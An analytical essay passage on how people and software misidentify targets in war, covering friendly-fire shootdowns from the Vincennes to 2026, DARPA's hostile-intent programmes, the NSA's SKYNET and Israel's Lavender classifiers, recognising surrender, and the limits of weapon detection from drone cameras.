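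In an exercise in June 1996, an American A-6 aircraft was towing a practice target for the Japanese destroyer Yuugiri. The ship's Phalanx gun locked onto the aircraft instead of the target and shot it down. Both crew members survived. An officer had also given the order to fire too early, before the aircraft was out of the gun's range.

In the Iran Air disaster of July 1988, people misread correct measurements. After the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down flight 655, killing all 290 people on board, Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, gave an account that made it look like an attacking warplane. Rear Admiral William Fogarty's official investigation contradicted him on several points, as Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* sets out:

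| | Crowe's first account | Fogarty's findings |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | More than 500 mph | 400 to 475 mph |
| Height | 7,000 to 9,000 feet, diving | 10,000 feet, climbing |
| Route | Outside the air corridor | Inside it |

The transponder evidence did not support an attack either. Crew members remembered a reply in Mode II, a military code. According to the fact-checking site Snopes, every console had shown Mode III, which civil and military aircraft share, and none had shown Mode II. Fogarty's report suggested that an operator had left the IFF equipment set to the area around Bandar Abbas airport after the airliner had flown on, and picked up a military aircraft on the ground. If so, the operator attributed a real Mode II reply to the wrong aircraft.

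The crew also took the airliner's silence on the radio as a sign of hostility. They had called it on military and civil emergency frequencies but not on the air traffic control frequencies, where its pilots were most likely to hear them.

Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines* reported leaked findings that the sailors were at fault, not the ship's Aegis radar and computer system. That is broadly fair, although altitude was easier to misread because the large displays did not show it beside each track. Even an autonomous weapon that read the altitude correctly would have had strong but false evidence of a military aircraft if its software had linked the Mode II reply to the airliner.

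A machine can also measure movement wrongly because people have misaligned it. In January 2020 an Iranian air-defence crew shot down Ukraine International Airlines flight 752 shortly after it left Tehran, killing all 176 people on board. Iran's civil aviation authority reported that the crew had moved their missile unit without realigning it, which put its bearings off by 107 degrees. As a result, it said, an airliner climbing away from the airport seemed to be approaching from another direction. Canada and Ukraine criticised the report as incomplete. On Iran's account, people made both the alignment error and the decision to fire, but an automatic weapon with the same misalignment would have had the same false bearing.

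### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

American Patriot batteries shot down two allied aircraft during the invasion of Iraq, killing three aircrew. Patriot has a semi-automatic mode, in which an operator must authorise each shot, and an automatic mode, in which it fires unless an operator stops it. In automatic mode it comes close to being an autonomous weapon under human supervision.

The first aircraft was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on 22 March. The Patriot software classed it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars much as the Harpy does. *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the British Ministry of Defence's summary of the RAF Board of Inquiry's findings, reports that the classification rules were very broad because they covered the many kinds of anti-radiation missile that exist worldwide. The Tornado met these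 rules when it began its descent. The board thought the rules should have been much narrower and based on the known threat from Iraq.

The rules also took account of the lack of an IFF reply. The Tornado's transponder had a fault, probably a loss of power that triggered no cockpit warning. The battery could have tried Mode 1, an unencrypted code that all coalition aircraft used, but nobody had loaded the codes. Neither clue against the Tornado showed hostility, because aircraft have to descend to land and transponders sometimes fail.

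The machine misidentified the aircraft, and people decided to fire. They had about a minute to decide and had been trained to engage early and trust the system. The board found that if they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed. The board also listed "autonomous" operation as a contributory factor, meaning that the battery lacked its usual communications with headquarters, not that the software was choosing targets by itself.

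Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* argues that automation and its speed were probably enough on their own to cause the loss, although other systems might have prevented it. The board's findings, however, suggest that the failed transponder mattered as much as the broad rules. The board concluded that a valid encrypted reply would have prevented both the classification and the engagement.

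The second aircraft was a US Navy F/A-18, shot down near Karbala on 2 April. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports US Central Command's findings. One battery mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile and told a command centre, which also labelled it a missile. A second battery then made the same mistake, and each report made the operators more confident. The two batteries shared a radar design and software and could make the same error, so their agreement was much weaker evidence than it seemed.

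John Hawley, an engineering psychologist who led the US Army's later work on keeping Patriot operators alert, puts more of the blame on the machine. According to his *Patriot Wars* (2017), commanders put their launchers on standby after the Tornado was lost, so that someone would take a second look before firing. Electromagnetic interference then produced a false missile track, and the officer in charge at the command centre ordered the launchers to "ready", meaning only to prepare. The batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired.

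Hawley's account and Central Command's summary disagree about whether anyone decided to fire. According to Hawley, the machine misidentified the target and fired, and the officer's error was failing to realise that the order would lead to a shot. According to Central Command's summary, the command centre ordered the launch.

Friendly flights outnumbered the enemy missiles Patriot engaged by more than 4,000 to one. The Defense Science Board counted 41,000 coalition flights in 30 days and nine engagements of enemy ballistic missiles. Two mistaken shootdowns in 41,000 flights is about one in 20,000, which would look excellent in a test. But because enemy missiles were so rare, two of the eleven engagements by US batteries hit friendly aircraft. The Board recommended giving operators more control. It also found that encrypted IFF had performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises.

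### Two missiles from the USS Gettysburg

The same IFF problem recurred in the Red Sea on 22 December 2024, when the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired at two F/A-18s returning to an American aircraft carrier. One missile destroyed a jet just after its two crew members had ejected, and the other narrowly missed the second jet. The ship's crew had identified the first jet as an anti-ship cruise missile fired by the Houthis, the Yemeni movement then attacking the fleet, according to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. Jets coming in to land fly towards the fleet, as an attacking missile would.

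The Washington Times (2025) reports that the cruiser's IFF had been failing intermittently and that a new shift did not know about it. The jets therefore appeared as "unknown", although other data should have marked them as friendly. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) adds that people on the cruiser thought all friendly aircraft had already landed.

A missing IFF reply is evidence that an aircraft is hostile only if the IFF set is working. Suppose a working set gets a reply from 98% of friendly aircraft and from no hostile ones. A missing reply is then 50 times as likely from a hostile aircraft as from a friendly one. A broken set gets no reply from either, so the likelihood ratio drops to one. The operators were treating a missing reply as evidence when it was not evidence either way. Software would make the same mistake unless it could detect the fault and change its likelihood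 table.

People made the decision to fire, and the Navy's investigators concluded that it was wrong given all the information available to the captain. He had lost track of the situation, and his team could not help him regain it. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) also blames too little joint training. The cruiser had operated with the rest of the group on only seven of the previous 45 days. The equipment was also at fault. TWZ reports that the Navy found the IFF problem on other ships and has spent more than $55 million since the incident correcting faults in the Aegis system.

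### Losses over Kuwait and near Hormuz in 2026

Early in the Iran war, three American F-15Es went down over Kuwait, and all six crew members ejected safely. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026), issued on 2 March, attributed the losses to Kuwaiti air defences, wording that suggested missiles fired from the ground. Two days later, The Aviationist's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Allegedly Involved in F-15E Friendly Fire Incident* (2026) relayed a *Wall Street Journal* report that a Kuwaiti fighter had shot down the jets, based on three people familiar with the first findings. Neither government had confirmed which weapon was used, according to Air Data News' *F-15 fighter jet crashed over Kuwait under unclear circumstances*.

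If the newspaper's sources are right, a pilot probably made the error. TWZ's *Kuwaiti F/A-18's Triple Friendly Fire Shootdown Gets Stranger By The Day* describes the engagement as within visual range, which makes it harder to explain than a long-range shot at a radar blip. No findings have been published, so it is too early to blame IFF or any other particular clue.

On 4 December 2026 an American F-16 crashed near the Strait of Hormuz, and the pilot survived. In a preliminary assessment, Central Command attributed the loss to "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft" (Slayton, 2026, *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’*). The full investigation is still under way, and the published information does not show whether a person or a machine misidentified the jet.

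### The drone that nobody assessed

The opposite error, failing to recognise an enemy, killed three American soldiers at Tower 22, a small base in Jordan, on 28 January 2024. US officials first told reporters that the base's defenders might have mistaken the attacking drone for an American one returning at the same time. Within days, an interim assessment suggested they had probably not detected it, perhaps because it flew so low (Horton, Nakashima and Oakford, *Drone that killed U.S. troops in Jordan probably went undetected*).

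The Army's full investigation, which The Washington Post (2025) obtained, supports neither version. Radar showed an unknown object approaching from the south, but nobody assessed it as a threat. The watch team and a powerful camera were following the American drone as it landed. Team members told investigators they had seen no drone on their screens, only two objects they took for birds or judged too far away to matter.

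The radar detected the drone, but the people watching it failed to identify the drone correctly. They had little help, because the base's radars did not classify whether an approaching object was a drone. A correct identification might not have stopped this one, because the Army had turned down the base's request for a system that could shoot drones down. But the drone appeared on the radar about four minutes before the explosion, which was long enough to order everyone to take cover.

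## Whether a machine can read hostile intent from what people do

If the defenders of Tower 22 had recognised the attacking drone, they would have known its purpose at once. The purpose of a person on foot is harder to judge. Someone walking towards the same base could be a bomber, a labourer looking for work or a lost traveller. Software that correctly detects a person would still have to infer their purpose from what they do, either over a few seconds of video or over months of records.

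### What software extracts from video

The software first finds people and vehicles in each frame. It then links the detections into tracks by predicting where each person should appear next, as radar software does, and by comparing clothing and build. If someone walks behind a building or into another camera's view, the software tries to match them to an earlier track by appearance, which engineers call re-identification. Pose software estimates where a person's joints are, and an action classifier labels a sequence of poses or images as, for example, "running", "digging" or "standing".

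All this takes detail that a drone's camera may not provide. A picture 1,920 pixels wide that covers 100 metres of ground has about 19 pixels per metre. At that scale, a standing adult seen from the side is about 35 pixels tall, with wrists about one pixel wide. From directly overhead, the adult is a blob about ten pixels across, and software can detect little about what the arms are doing.

Software can also learn what normally happens in a place and flag departures from it. A common score is −log p, where p is how often a behaviour occurs in the training footage, so rarer behaviour scores higher. If one vehicle in a thousand stops on a certain bridge, a stopped vehicle gets a high score, even though most vehicles that stop on a bridge have probably broken down. Stopping there is evidence of hostility only if hostile drivers do it more often than neutral ones, and the score contains no information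 about hostile drivers.

Even a perfect label for what someone is doing doesn't show why they are doing it. "Standing near the gate for 20 minutes" fits both a lookout and someone waiting for a lift. Software could learn from labelled examples to tell the two apart, but footage of real attackers preparing an attack is scarce. Actors can stage such footage, but software trained on it learns how actors behave. In *Day Zero Ethics for Military AI*, Daniels and Williams (2020) described a known lack of research on how reliably image recognition identifies certain kinds of human behaviour, and wrote that datasets with the subtleties of a particular operating environment mostly did not exist.

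### Warnings as tests

Daniels and Williams were advising a programme that tried to get round this problem by making people react. It was Urban Reconnaissance through Supervised Autonomy (URSA), a programme of the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military. Drones and ground robots would move through a city ahead of a patrol, give people instructions and record how they responded. URSA was not a weapon, and according to DARPA's official programme page, *URSA*, humans would make the final decision whether to step up the response to a suspected threat.

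URSA was modelled on a military checkpoint. In Defense One's *Can AI and autonomous systems detect hostile intent?*, Philip Root, the army officer who managed URSA, describes a van approaching at 55 miles an hour. Soldiers have 15 seconds between first seeing it and the moment it could explode. A van full of explosives looks the same from outside as a van full of children, so the soldiers put out a stop sign, then send up a flare or fire warning shots if their rules allow it. Root says that ignoring one warning, or even several, does not make the van a target, but that at some point the driver has failed "a number of tests".

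At that speed the van covers about 370 metres in 15 seconds. An alert driver needs roughly five seconds to notice a warning and stop, so the soldiers have time for about three warnings if they start immediately.

Soldiers also learn less from the warnings than the number of warnings suggests. Suppose one driver in a thousand is an attacker, and nine in ten attackers ignore the sign, as do one in twenty ordinary drivers. A driver who ignores it then has a 1.8% chance of being an attacker. If nine in ten attackers also ignore the flare, and one in ten ordinary drivers would, ignoring both seems to raise the chance to 14%. But ordinary drivers who ignored the sign may have failed brakes or be rushing someone to hospital, which makes them more likely than other drivers to ignore the flare too. If half of them do, the chance is only about 3%.

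People have made fatal errors in this situation. In March 2005 American soldiers near Baghdad airport fired on a car carrying Giuliana Sgrena, an Italian journalist whose kidnappers had just released her. They killed Nicola Calipari, the intelligence officer escorting her. American investigators concluded that the driver had not responded to a spotlight and warning shots. Italian investigators pointed to the lack of warning signs on the road and to the soldiers' stress and inexperience.

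DARPA's URSA programme would have used drones to challenge people in the street, much as they are challenged at a checkpoint. As Root explains in Defense One's *Here's the Key Innovation in DARPA AI Project*, a drone would approach an unknown person, deliver a message such as "turn north", and watch the response. It might do this several times. A human would receive the video, the location and a record of the responses, and would become more involved as suspicion grew. Paul Scharre, a defence analyst who advised the programme, was comfortable with machines that present facts to people but less so with machines that make judgments. He thought machines were not very good at deciding whether someone was a combatant.

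This kind of test works best when obeying would defeat an attacker's purpose. A car bomber who obeys a stop sign 300 metres away has failed. But a lookout loses very little by obeying an order to turn north, and may well comply more readily than an innocent person who resents it.

Root expected that resentment. He told the trade publication FCW, in an interview republished by Defense One, that suspects who get angry under interrogation are often innocent, and that someone having a bad day might throw a rock at a drone. People might also be deaf or unable to hear the message over street noise. He suggested shining a laser on the ground to check that they had noticed, and perhaps playing a popping sound that fighters and civilians might respond to differently. Almost no data existed on how people react to drones that behave like this, and he accepted that the project might terrorise the population.

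His account also shows how easily a test can turn into a presumption. He said that anyone left after the warnings "would then have hostile intent", but later said that people who stayed outside might have a very good reason. The second statement is clearly better, for the same reasons that apply to civilians who stay behind in an evacuated district.

Root said of the programme as a whole, "I'm not convinced that it's going to work." He was certain its answers would contain errors but thought they would be better than nothing. That is plausible if a human treats the answers as a reason to look more closely, but a patrol that relied on them to identify attackers could do worse than one without them.

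### What came of URSA and its successor

Nextgov's *Can battlefield drones spot threats to troops?* (2019) lists four companies with first-phase contracts worth a combined $22.6 million. Only one of them, Soar Technology, led a team into the second phase, according to Kitware, a software company on that team. Kitware's job was to detect and re-identify people and recognise their activities, using fixed cameras and cameras on drones and ground robots. The team planned to run field tests until spring 2022.

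In April 2023 DARPA demonstrated the system to senior officers of the US Army's military police. Colonel Jonathan Bennett, who was there, writes that they were "highly impressed", but he gives no figures. Neither DARPA nor its contractors appear to have published any measure of how often URSA judged people correctly.

The nearest published result is from a separate evaluation in July 2022, in which the US Army Research Laboratory had three companies use off-the-shelf technology to try to detect unknown people near a site and respond to them. It concluded that the technology could be used for limited surveillance and reconnaissance, which falls far short of identifying hostile intent.

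In October 2020, DARPA invited proposals for a follow-up project called Non-Escalatory Engagement to reduce Dimensionality (NEED). According to the call, which appears in Intelligence Community News' *DARPA seeks NEED proposals*, software cannot accurately separate threats from non-threats just by watching, because city life is too complicated and threats are too rare. Human judgment, though "replete with cognitive bias and imperfect memory", remained the most reliable method.

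NEED was supposed to find tests that would not make people angrier. Route Fifty describes a person sitting at a bus stop opposite a military site when a robot vehicle parks and blocks their view. If the person moves to where the site is visible again, that suggests surveillance, and if they stay seated, they are probably waiting for the bus.

This is a cleverer test than "turn north", because it deprives a spy of something that an ordinary passenger should not mind losing. It is still far from conclusive, because passengers also want to see the road and know whether their bus is coming, and many people would move away from a military robot that had just parked in front of them.

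DARPA asked each applicant for ten such encounters, with the expected responses and how a robot would detect them. It assumed the robot could detect only a person's track, pose, simple actions such as running or standing, and whether the person obeyed a simple request. DARPA set no minimum accuracy, but it planned to compare the whole system with an unaided person who only watched, measuring sensitivity (the share of real threats caught) and specificity (the share of harmless people correctly cleared).

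That plan was sensible because a system can reach almost any sensitivity by flagging everyone as suspicious. No results from NEED appear to be public, so it is unclear whether a robot that blocks people's view does better than a soldier watching from a window.

Artificial intelligence has improved greatly since 2020, particularly vision-language models, which can describe an image and answer questions about it. DARPA still considers large vision-language models and object detectors weak at picking out relevant events in video, because the evidence is spread over time and does not show up in any single frame. In August 2026 it issued a call for proposals, *Semantically-Aware ISR*, for software that can do this on small reconnaissance drones. The examples in the call include a vehicle that stops where vehicles normally don't, a crowd that disperses unusually fast, and a person who loiters near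 something valuable. Large vision-language models also need more power than these drones can supply, since the smallest have only a few watts for computing.

This is an agency's case for funding new research, not a test result, and the power limit matters less for a large aircraft or a computer on the ground. Better models may well recognise these events before long, but they would not remove the second problem in the 2020 call, because threats would still be rare. The 2026 call also excludes any system that makes lethal decisions. The software is meant to select video to send to an operator, so picking out a harmless loiterer mainly wastes a little bandwidth.

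### Strikes on patterns of life

In signature strikes, the United States has killed people on weaker evidence than URSA would have gathered. Human drone operators carried out these strikes, sometimes after watching for only a few hours. Maya Brehm cites the strikes in arguing against target profiles for people.

The profiles also relied on what people did, which does not establish why they did it. In 2012 the *New York Times* reported that some State Department officials thought the CIA's criteria were too lax. The officials pointed out that men loading fertiliser onto a lorry might be bomb-makers or farmers. Watching for longer would help in some cases, for example if the lorry drove to a field.

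In August 2012 an American strike in Yemen killed Salem bin Ali Jaber, a cleric who had preached against al-Qaeda, and his relative Waleed, a policeman. They were meeting three suspected militants who had asked to talk to Salem. An argument against al-Qaeda and a conversation among its members would look much the same from the air. *Killer algorithms*, an opinion article in The Jordan Times, blames a "semi-automated targeting matrix" that processed signals data. The US government has not published how it chose the target, so software's role is unproven.

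Nobody can calculate an error rate for signature strikes, because the attackers often did not know whom they had killed. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism counted 413 American drone strikes of all kinds in Pakistan between June 2004 and February 2015. It estimated that they killed 2,438 to 3,942 people, including 416 to 959 civilians.

### Searching phone records for couriers

One attempt to automate this kind of inference did come with error rates. The Intercept (2015) published slides that Edward Snowden had leaked from the US National Security Agency. NSA's *SKYNET* (2012) describes a search for al-Qaeda couriers, who carried messages by hand because the group distrusted phones. The analysts had records from about 55 million phone identifiers in Pakistan (not 55 million people, since one person can have several SIM cards). For each identifier, they calculated 80 features of calling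 and travel. The Intercept reports that a related presentation lists behaviour such as frequent changes of SIM card or handset, taking only incoming calls, overnight trips, and travel from Peshawar to Lahore and back.

The analysts knew of only seven pairs of phone number and SIM card that couriers used. They trained the software on six of the pairs and on 100,000 random Pakistani phones, then checked whether it could find the seventh, and repeated this until each pair had been left out once. They assumed that none of the random phones belonged to a courier.

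The analysts' first method averaged the couriers' features and looked for phones close to the average. A random forest, which trains many decision trees on different random parts of the data, worked better. Each tree sorts phones by a series of yes-or-no questions, and a phone's score depends on how many trees classify it as a courier's. Later the analysts added training examples from intelligence reports that contained the word "courier" and kept phones with "interesting" travel patterns.

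| Method | Other phones wrongly flagged when half the couriers are missed | Phones in the top 500 already under surveillance |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 50% | 0.64 expected |
| Closeness to the average courier | 20% | Not given |
| Random forest, known couriers | 0.18% | 5 |
| Random forest, with added phones | 0.008% | 21 |

Popular Science's *Can The NSA’s Machines Recognize A Terrorist?* calculated that a false alarm rate of 0.18% among 55 million phones would produce about 99,000 false alarms. If 100 of the phones belonged to couriers, the software would find 50 of them, and only about one flagged phone in 2,000 would be a courier's. At a rate of 0.008%, there would be 4,400 false alarms, and about one flagged phone in 90 would be a courier's.

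Even these rates are unreliable, because a 50% miss rate measured on seven pairs depends on only three or four of them. According to SC Magazine's *Is an NSA algorithm really killing thousands of innocent people?*, Patrick Ball, research director of the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, thought the random forest was a good algorithm but said the training data were insufficient and unrepresentative and the validation was inadequate.

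The analysts took the 21 phones under surveillance as a sign that their approach was promising. The count was far higher than chance would produce. But being under surveillance does not make someone a courier, and the slides do not show whether the count excluded phones the analysts had used for training.

The highest-scoring phone that had travelled to Peshawar and Lahore probably belonged to Ahmad Zaidan, Al Jazeera's bureau chief in Islamabad. He had interviewed Osama bin Laden and regularly met militants for his work. The slides label him a member of al-Qaeda, which he "absolutely" denied to The Intercept. He was already on a US terrorism watch list, so the label probably did not come from the classifier.

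A *Guardian* article of February 2016, reproduced on cur.at, defends the result on the grounds that the software searched for people who travelled to al-Qaeda members and carried information back, as a journalist who interviews them does. The article also points out that couriers are worth following rather than killing, and that nothing in the slides connects this experiment to a kill list. Press reports that made this connection were speculating, although The Intercept quotes Michael Hayden, a former NSA director, as saying in 2014 that "we kill people based on metadata".

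The defence is right about the software, but it is also a reason not to use such a match as a target profile. The classifier correctly found someone who moved like a courier, but he moved that way because he was a journalist, and phone records contain no feature that separates journalists from couriers. His name might have been useful to investigators as a lead, but a weapon with the same profile would have attacked a civilian.

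### Lavender

Israel's army reportedly used a classifier of this general kind to choose people to kill. *‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for the Israeli magazines *+972* and *Local Call*, relied on six intelligence officers who had served in the war in Gaza. They said a program called Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. In the first weeks of the war, the army gave general approval to act on the program's lists, although officers knew that about 10% of the marks were errors. Some of the people marked had only a loose connection to an armed group, or none. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to check that the target was a man.

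Lavender is a decision aid, not an autonomous weapon, because officers approved the attacks and aircrews carried them out. But if the account is accurate, the human reviewers could only catch errors in which the software had marked a woman, and would miss a male civilian marked by mistake.

Human Rights Watch (2024) inferred how a system like Lavender probably works from a February 2023 talk by the head of AI at Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence agency, and a 2021 book by the unit's commander. The book describes a similar "target machine" that uses features such as social connections, membership of a chat group with a known militant, and repeated changes of phone or address. Lavender's actual features are not public. Officers reportedly set the score above which a person could become a target.

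The talk describes positive-unlabelled learning. The software learns from people whom the army has already identified as militants and from a much larger group whose status nobody has established. In the simplest version, it estimates how likely a person with certain features is to be on the army's existing list, and converts that into a probability of membership:

p(member | features) = p(on the list | features) ÷ c

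Here c is the share of all members who are already on the list. If a person's chance of being on the list is 30% and the army has identified half of all members, the probability that the person is a member is 60%. If the army has identified 90% of members, the probability is 33%. Nobody knows c exactly, because calculating it requires knowing how many members have not been found. The formula also assumes that the listed members are typical of the rest, but they may be more careless.

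War can also make a behaviour useless as evidence of hostile intent. Changing address often might be good evidence in a quiet year if militants do it far more than other people. But after Israel ordered more than a million people to leave northern Gaza in October 2023, frequent moves became ordinary civilian behaviour. Human Rights Watch makes a similar point about phones, which people in a war zone swap, lose or replace.

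Comparing Lavender with the NSA's classifier shows how much the number of real targets matters. If 10% of Lavender's 37,000 marks were wrong, it wrongly marked 3,700 of Gaza's roughly 2.2 million inhabitants.

| | NSA classifier, first random forest | Lavender, as reported |
|---|---|---|
| Number searched | 55 million phones | About 2.2 million people |
| Wrongly flagged | 99,000 | 3,700 |
| Share of non-targets wrongly flagged | 0.18% | About 0.17% |
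| Share of flags that are wrong | Over 99.9%, if 100 phones are couriers' | About 10% |

The two false alarm rates are almost the same (Lavender's would be higher if the army left children out of the search). The share of flags that are correct differs so much because Gaza had tens of thousands of suspected militants, while couriers in Pakistan were extremely rare. So a profile whose flags are wrong one time in ten in one war could be wrong almost every time in another.

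The Israeli army (IDF) rejected the account in a statement to the *Guardian*, saying it uses no AI system that identifies militants or tries to predict whether someone is one. It described the supposed system as "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence and said its directives require analysts to examine each target independently.

Part of this could be true even if Abraham's report is accurate, because officers can neglect a directive. The denial that any predictive system exists is harder to accept, because in the 2023 talk an officer of Unit 8200 described a machine-learning tool "for finding new terrorists" that the army had first used in Gaza in 2021. Human Rights Watch believes this tool was either Lavender or built on the same technology. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* cautions that nobody can fully check the reports unless the army gives access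 to its systems. The 10% figure comes from anonymous officers, and it is unclear what they counted as an error.

Ynetnews relays one officer's view that the software was more reliable than a soldier who had lost friends in the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, because it "operates objectively". Grief does distort judgment, and a score does not vary with the mood of the person reading it, but the score does depend on whom the army listed as militants. Human Rights Watch worries that Israeli authorities define terrorist groups very broadly. The IDF's statement treats any member of an armed group as a lawful target. The ICRC's 2009 guidance limits this to members whose continuing role is to fight, which would exclude a cook or a clerk who has many of the same contacts as a fighter.

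Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) argues that Lavender's list could have been a useful starting point if enough analysts had examined every name. This seems to have been feasible. Reviewing all 37,000 names for 20 seconds each would take about 206 hours, while 100 analysts working ten hours a day could spend an hour on each name and finish in 37 days.

According to Abraham, the army usually attacked these people at home at night, when their families were there, because they were easiest to find there. A sleeping person does nothing that could confirm or contradict the score. If the army had waited until the person took part in military activity, an observer would have had evidence that did not depend on phone records.

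### Recognising surrender and injury

An attacker must also notice when someone has stopped fighting. Nathan Wood argues that surrender is often easy to recognise, and this holds for a soldier who stands in the open with raised hands. Injury is harder to recognise. The law protects a soldier whose wounds have left him unconscious or otherwise unable to defend himself, but not one who is asleep or waiting in ambush. All three may be lying still, and pose software could give them the same label.

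Hinck, Schöttler and colleagues (2023), in *A Cross-Frequency Protective Emblem*, propose training software to recognise wounded and surrendering people. Footage from Ukraine of a human-controlled drone dropping grenades on a soldier who appeared to be injured partly prompted the proposal. They plan to collect drone videos from the internet and military archives, label them, and train a pose-based classifier that at least separates protected people from others. If the classifier recognised a protected person, the weapon would abort the attack or ask an operator. The paper includes no trained model or error rates.

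One of its suggestions is to treat everyone who is not actively fighting as protected, so that the software has to recognise combatants and exclude everyone else. This would spare unconscious soldiers, but also soldiers who are asleep or lying in ambush, whom the law allows an enemy to attack, so armies would probably object. The software would also have to recognise hostile behaviour, which URSA struggled to do.

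Hinck and colleagues also suggest fitting every portable weapon with a radio tag, whose movements might show whether the soldier carrying the weapon was injured. This would work only if every manufacturer fitted the tags and every army left them on, even though the tags would help an enemy's weapons find that army's own soldiers.

Soldiers have surrendered to human-controlled drones. In the 1991 Gulf War, Iraqi soldiers waved white cloths at an American reconnaissance drone. In May 2023, a Russian soldier in a trench near Bakhmut pleaded by gesture with the Ukrainian drones attacking him. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that the operators decided to spare him and dropped a note telling him to follow a drone to Ukrainian lines. Designers could include white cloths in a training set, but the Russian soldier was improvising, and he survived because someone watching the video understood what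 he wanted.

How reliably a weapon must recognise surrender depends partly on how long it is in the air. Robert Sparrow argued in *Twenty Seconds to Comply* (2015) that it can be ethical to use an autonomous weapon that cannot reliably recognise surrender if its targets have very little time to surrender between launch and impact. An artillery shell cannot recognise surrender either, and the gun crew cannot recall it. The argument is much weaker for a weapon that circles for hours, because soldiers who were fighting when it took off may have surrendered long before it finds them.

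## What carrying or using an object shows about a person

Soldiers usually put their weapons down before surrendering, so detecting a rifle in someone's hands could help software distinguish people who are fighting from those who have stopped. How much it helps depends on whether the software can recognise the object and on what the object shows about the person holding it. Most of the research is about recognition, but a machine that recognised every rifle could still mistake an armed policeman for a combatant and shoot him.

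### How software finds a weapon and its holder

A weapon detector is a neural network trained on images in which people have drawn a box around each weapon. Given a new image, it outputs boxes, each with a score. Engineers count a box as correct if it overlaps enough with one that a person drew. They report precision, the share of detections that are correct, and recall, the share of real weapons that the detector finds. Average precision combines the two into one figure, where 100 is perfect.

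*A Multi-Task Deep Learning Framework for Real-Time Intelligent Video Surveillance* (Dumitru and Spînu, 2026) describes a detector for ground cameras built at Romania's Military Technical Academy. It treats guns, knives and blunt objects as a single class. The training images also included phones, wallets, banknotes and cards, without bounding boxes, so that the network would learn to ignore them. On 2,191 new images from the same collections, precision was 94.3% and recall was 90.2%.

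The precision figure is high partly because about four in five test images contained a weapon. The results imply roughly one false detection for every 20 images. If one in a thousand images from a street showed a weapon, the same rate would produce about 50 false detections for each correct one.

To cut false alarms, the system raises an alert only if a detection persists over several frames. As with the Swedish drone's distance estimates, this helps with errors that vary between frames, such as a passing shadow, but not with an object that looks like a gun in every frame.

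The software also has to work out who is holding the weapon. Otherwise, an autonomous weapon could detect a rifle correctly but shoot someone standing next to the person holding it. The obvious method, choosing the person whose box overlaps most with the weapon's box, often fails in a crowd, because a long rifle held diagonally has a large box that may include several people. Basit, Munir and colleagues (2020), in *Localizing Firearm Carriers by Identifying Human-Object Pairs*, instead paired every detected person with every detected firearm and trained a network to judge which pairs belonged together. On their collection of 3,128 images, this raised average precision from 70.6 to 78.5.

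Body pose can provide further evidence when a gun is hard to see. Ruiz-Santaquiteria, Velasco-Mata and colleagues (2020), in *Handgun detection using combined human pose and weapon appearance*, used pose software to locate each hand, then gave a network an image of the area around the hand and a stick figure of the body. The network detected 249 of 297 handguns, compared with 219 for a version that used only the hand images, but false alarms rose from 6 to 22.

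In their examples, pose helped when the gun was blurred or mostly hidden. Mistakes are also hardest to spot in those cases, because the software is relying on the person's stance, and someone holding a drill or a camera may stand the same way. Pose is unlikely to help with a soldier whose rifle is slung over his shoulder, since the training images mostly showed people in shooting poses.

### From a ground camera to a drone

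Detectors can lose much of their accuracy when used with a different camera on the ground. The pose-based detector found 84% of the handguns in images similar to its training data, but only 34% in images from another set of security cameras.

Detectors trained on staged scenes also perform poorly on real ones. In *CCTV-Gun*, Yellapragada, Li and colleagues (2023) tested five detectors on security footage of real robberies and shootings. The best average precision for handguns was 57.4 when the detectors had trained on other images from that footage, but 11.7 when they had trained only on scenes with actors. The real footage had low resolution, and hands often covered most of the gun. Detectors have improved since 2023, but they still cannot recover detail that the camera did not record.

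Drones have the same problem. In a drone picture that covers 100 metres of ground at 19 pixels per metre, a 90-centimetre rifle is about 17 pixels long and its barrel is less than half a pixel wide. A 20-centimetre pistol is only four pixels long, while handguns in the real crime footage averaged 16. For the pistol to reach 16 pixels, the picture could cover only 24 metres of ground. To match the 47-pixel average in the clearest of the staged scenes, it could cover only about eight metres.

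A zoom lens can provide this detail from far away, but it narrows the view and may cut out the surroundings needed to understand what the person is doing. Without zoom, even a whole person can look tiny. *Person Recognition in Aerial Surveillance* (2025), a survey, covers image collections recorded from heights of below 10 metres to above 120, in which a person may span as few as 2 to 32 pixels. *TDBench* (2025) found that AI models generally became worse at detecting vehicles, which are far larger than rifles, as a simulated camera rose from 5 to 150 metres.

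A weapon is also harder to see from some angles. A rifle pointed straight at the camera shows little more than its muzzle, and a soldier's head and shoulders may hide one held against the chest from a camera overhead. In a small ground test reported in *Firearm Detection and Segmentation Using an Ensemble of Semantic Neural Networks* (2020), software recognised a rifle in 15 of 16 images when a man held it high, and did less well when he held it lower.

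Darkness reduces accuracy, though not always by much. When Ruiz-Santaquiteria and colleagues darkened their test images, average precision fell from 84 to 76. In *Assessing thermal imagery integration into object detection methods* (2022), models that used thermal images still detected people from a drone at 76 metres, but one of them labelled the cooling units on a shop roof as cars. Finding a warm body is also much easier than identifying what it is holding, since a cold rifle and a cold metal pipe may have much the same outline.

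A gun under a coat is harder still to detect. It may show up in a thermal image if its temperature differs from the surrounding clothing's, which is the idea behind *Concealed Weapon Detection Using Thermal Cameras*. This faint contrast would probably be undetectable from a drone 100 metres up, and a thermal camera can't show what is inside a closed car.

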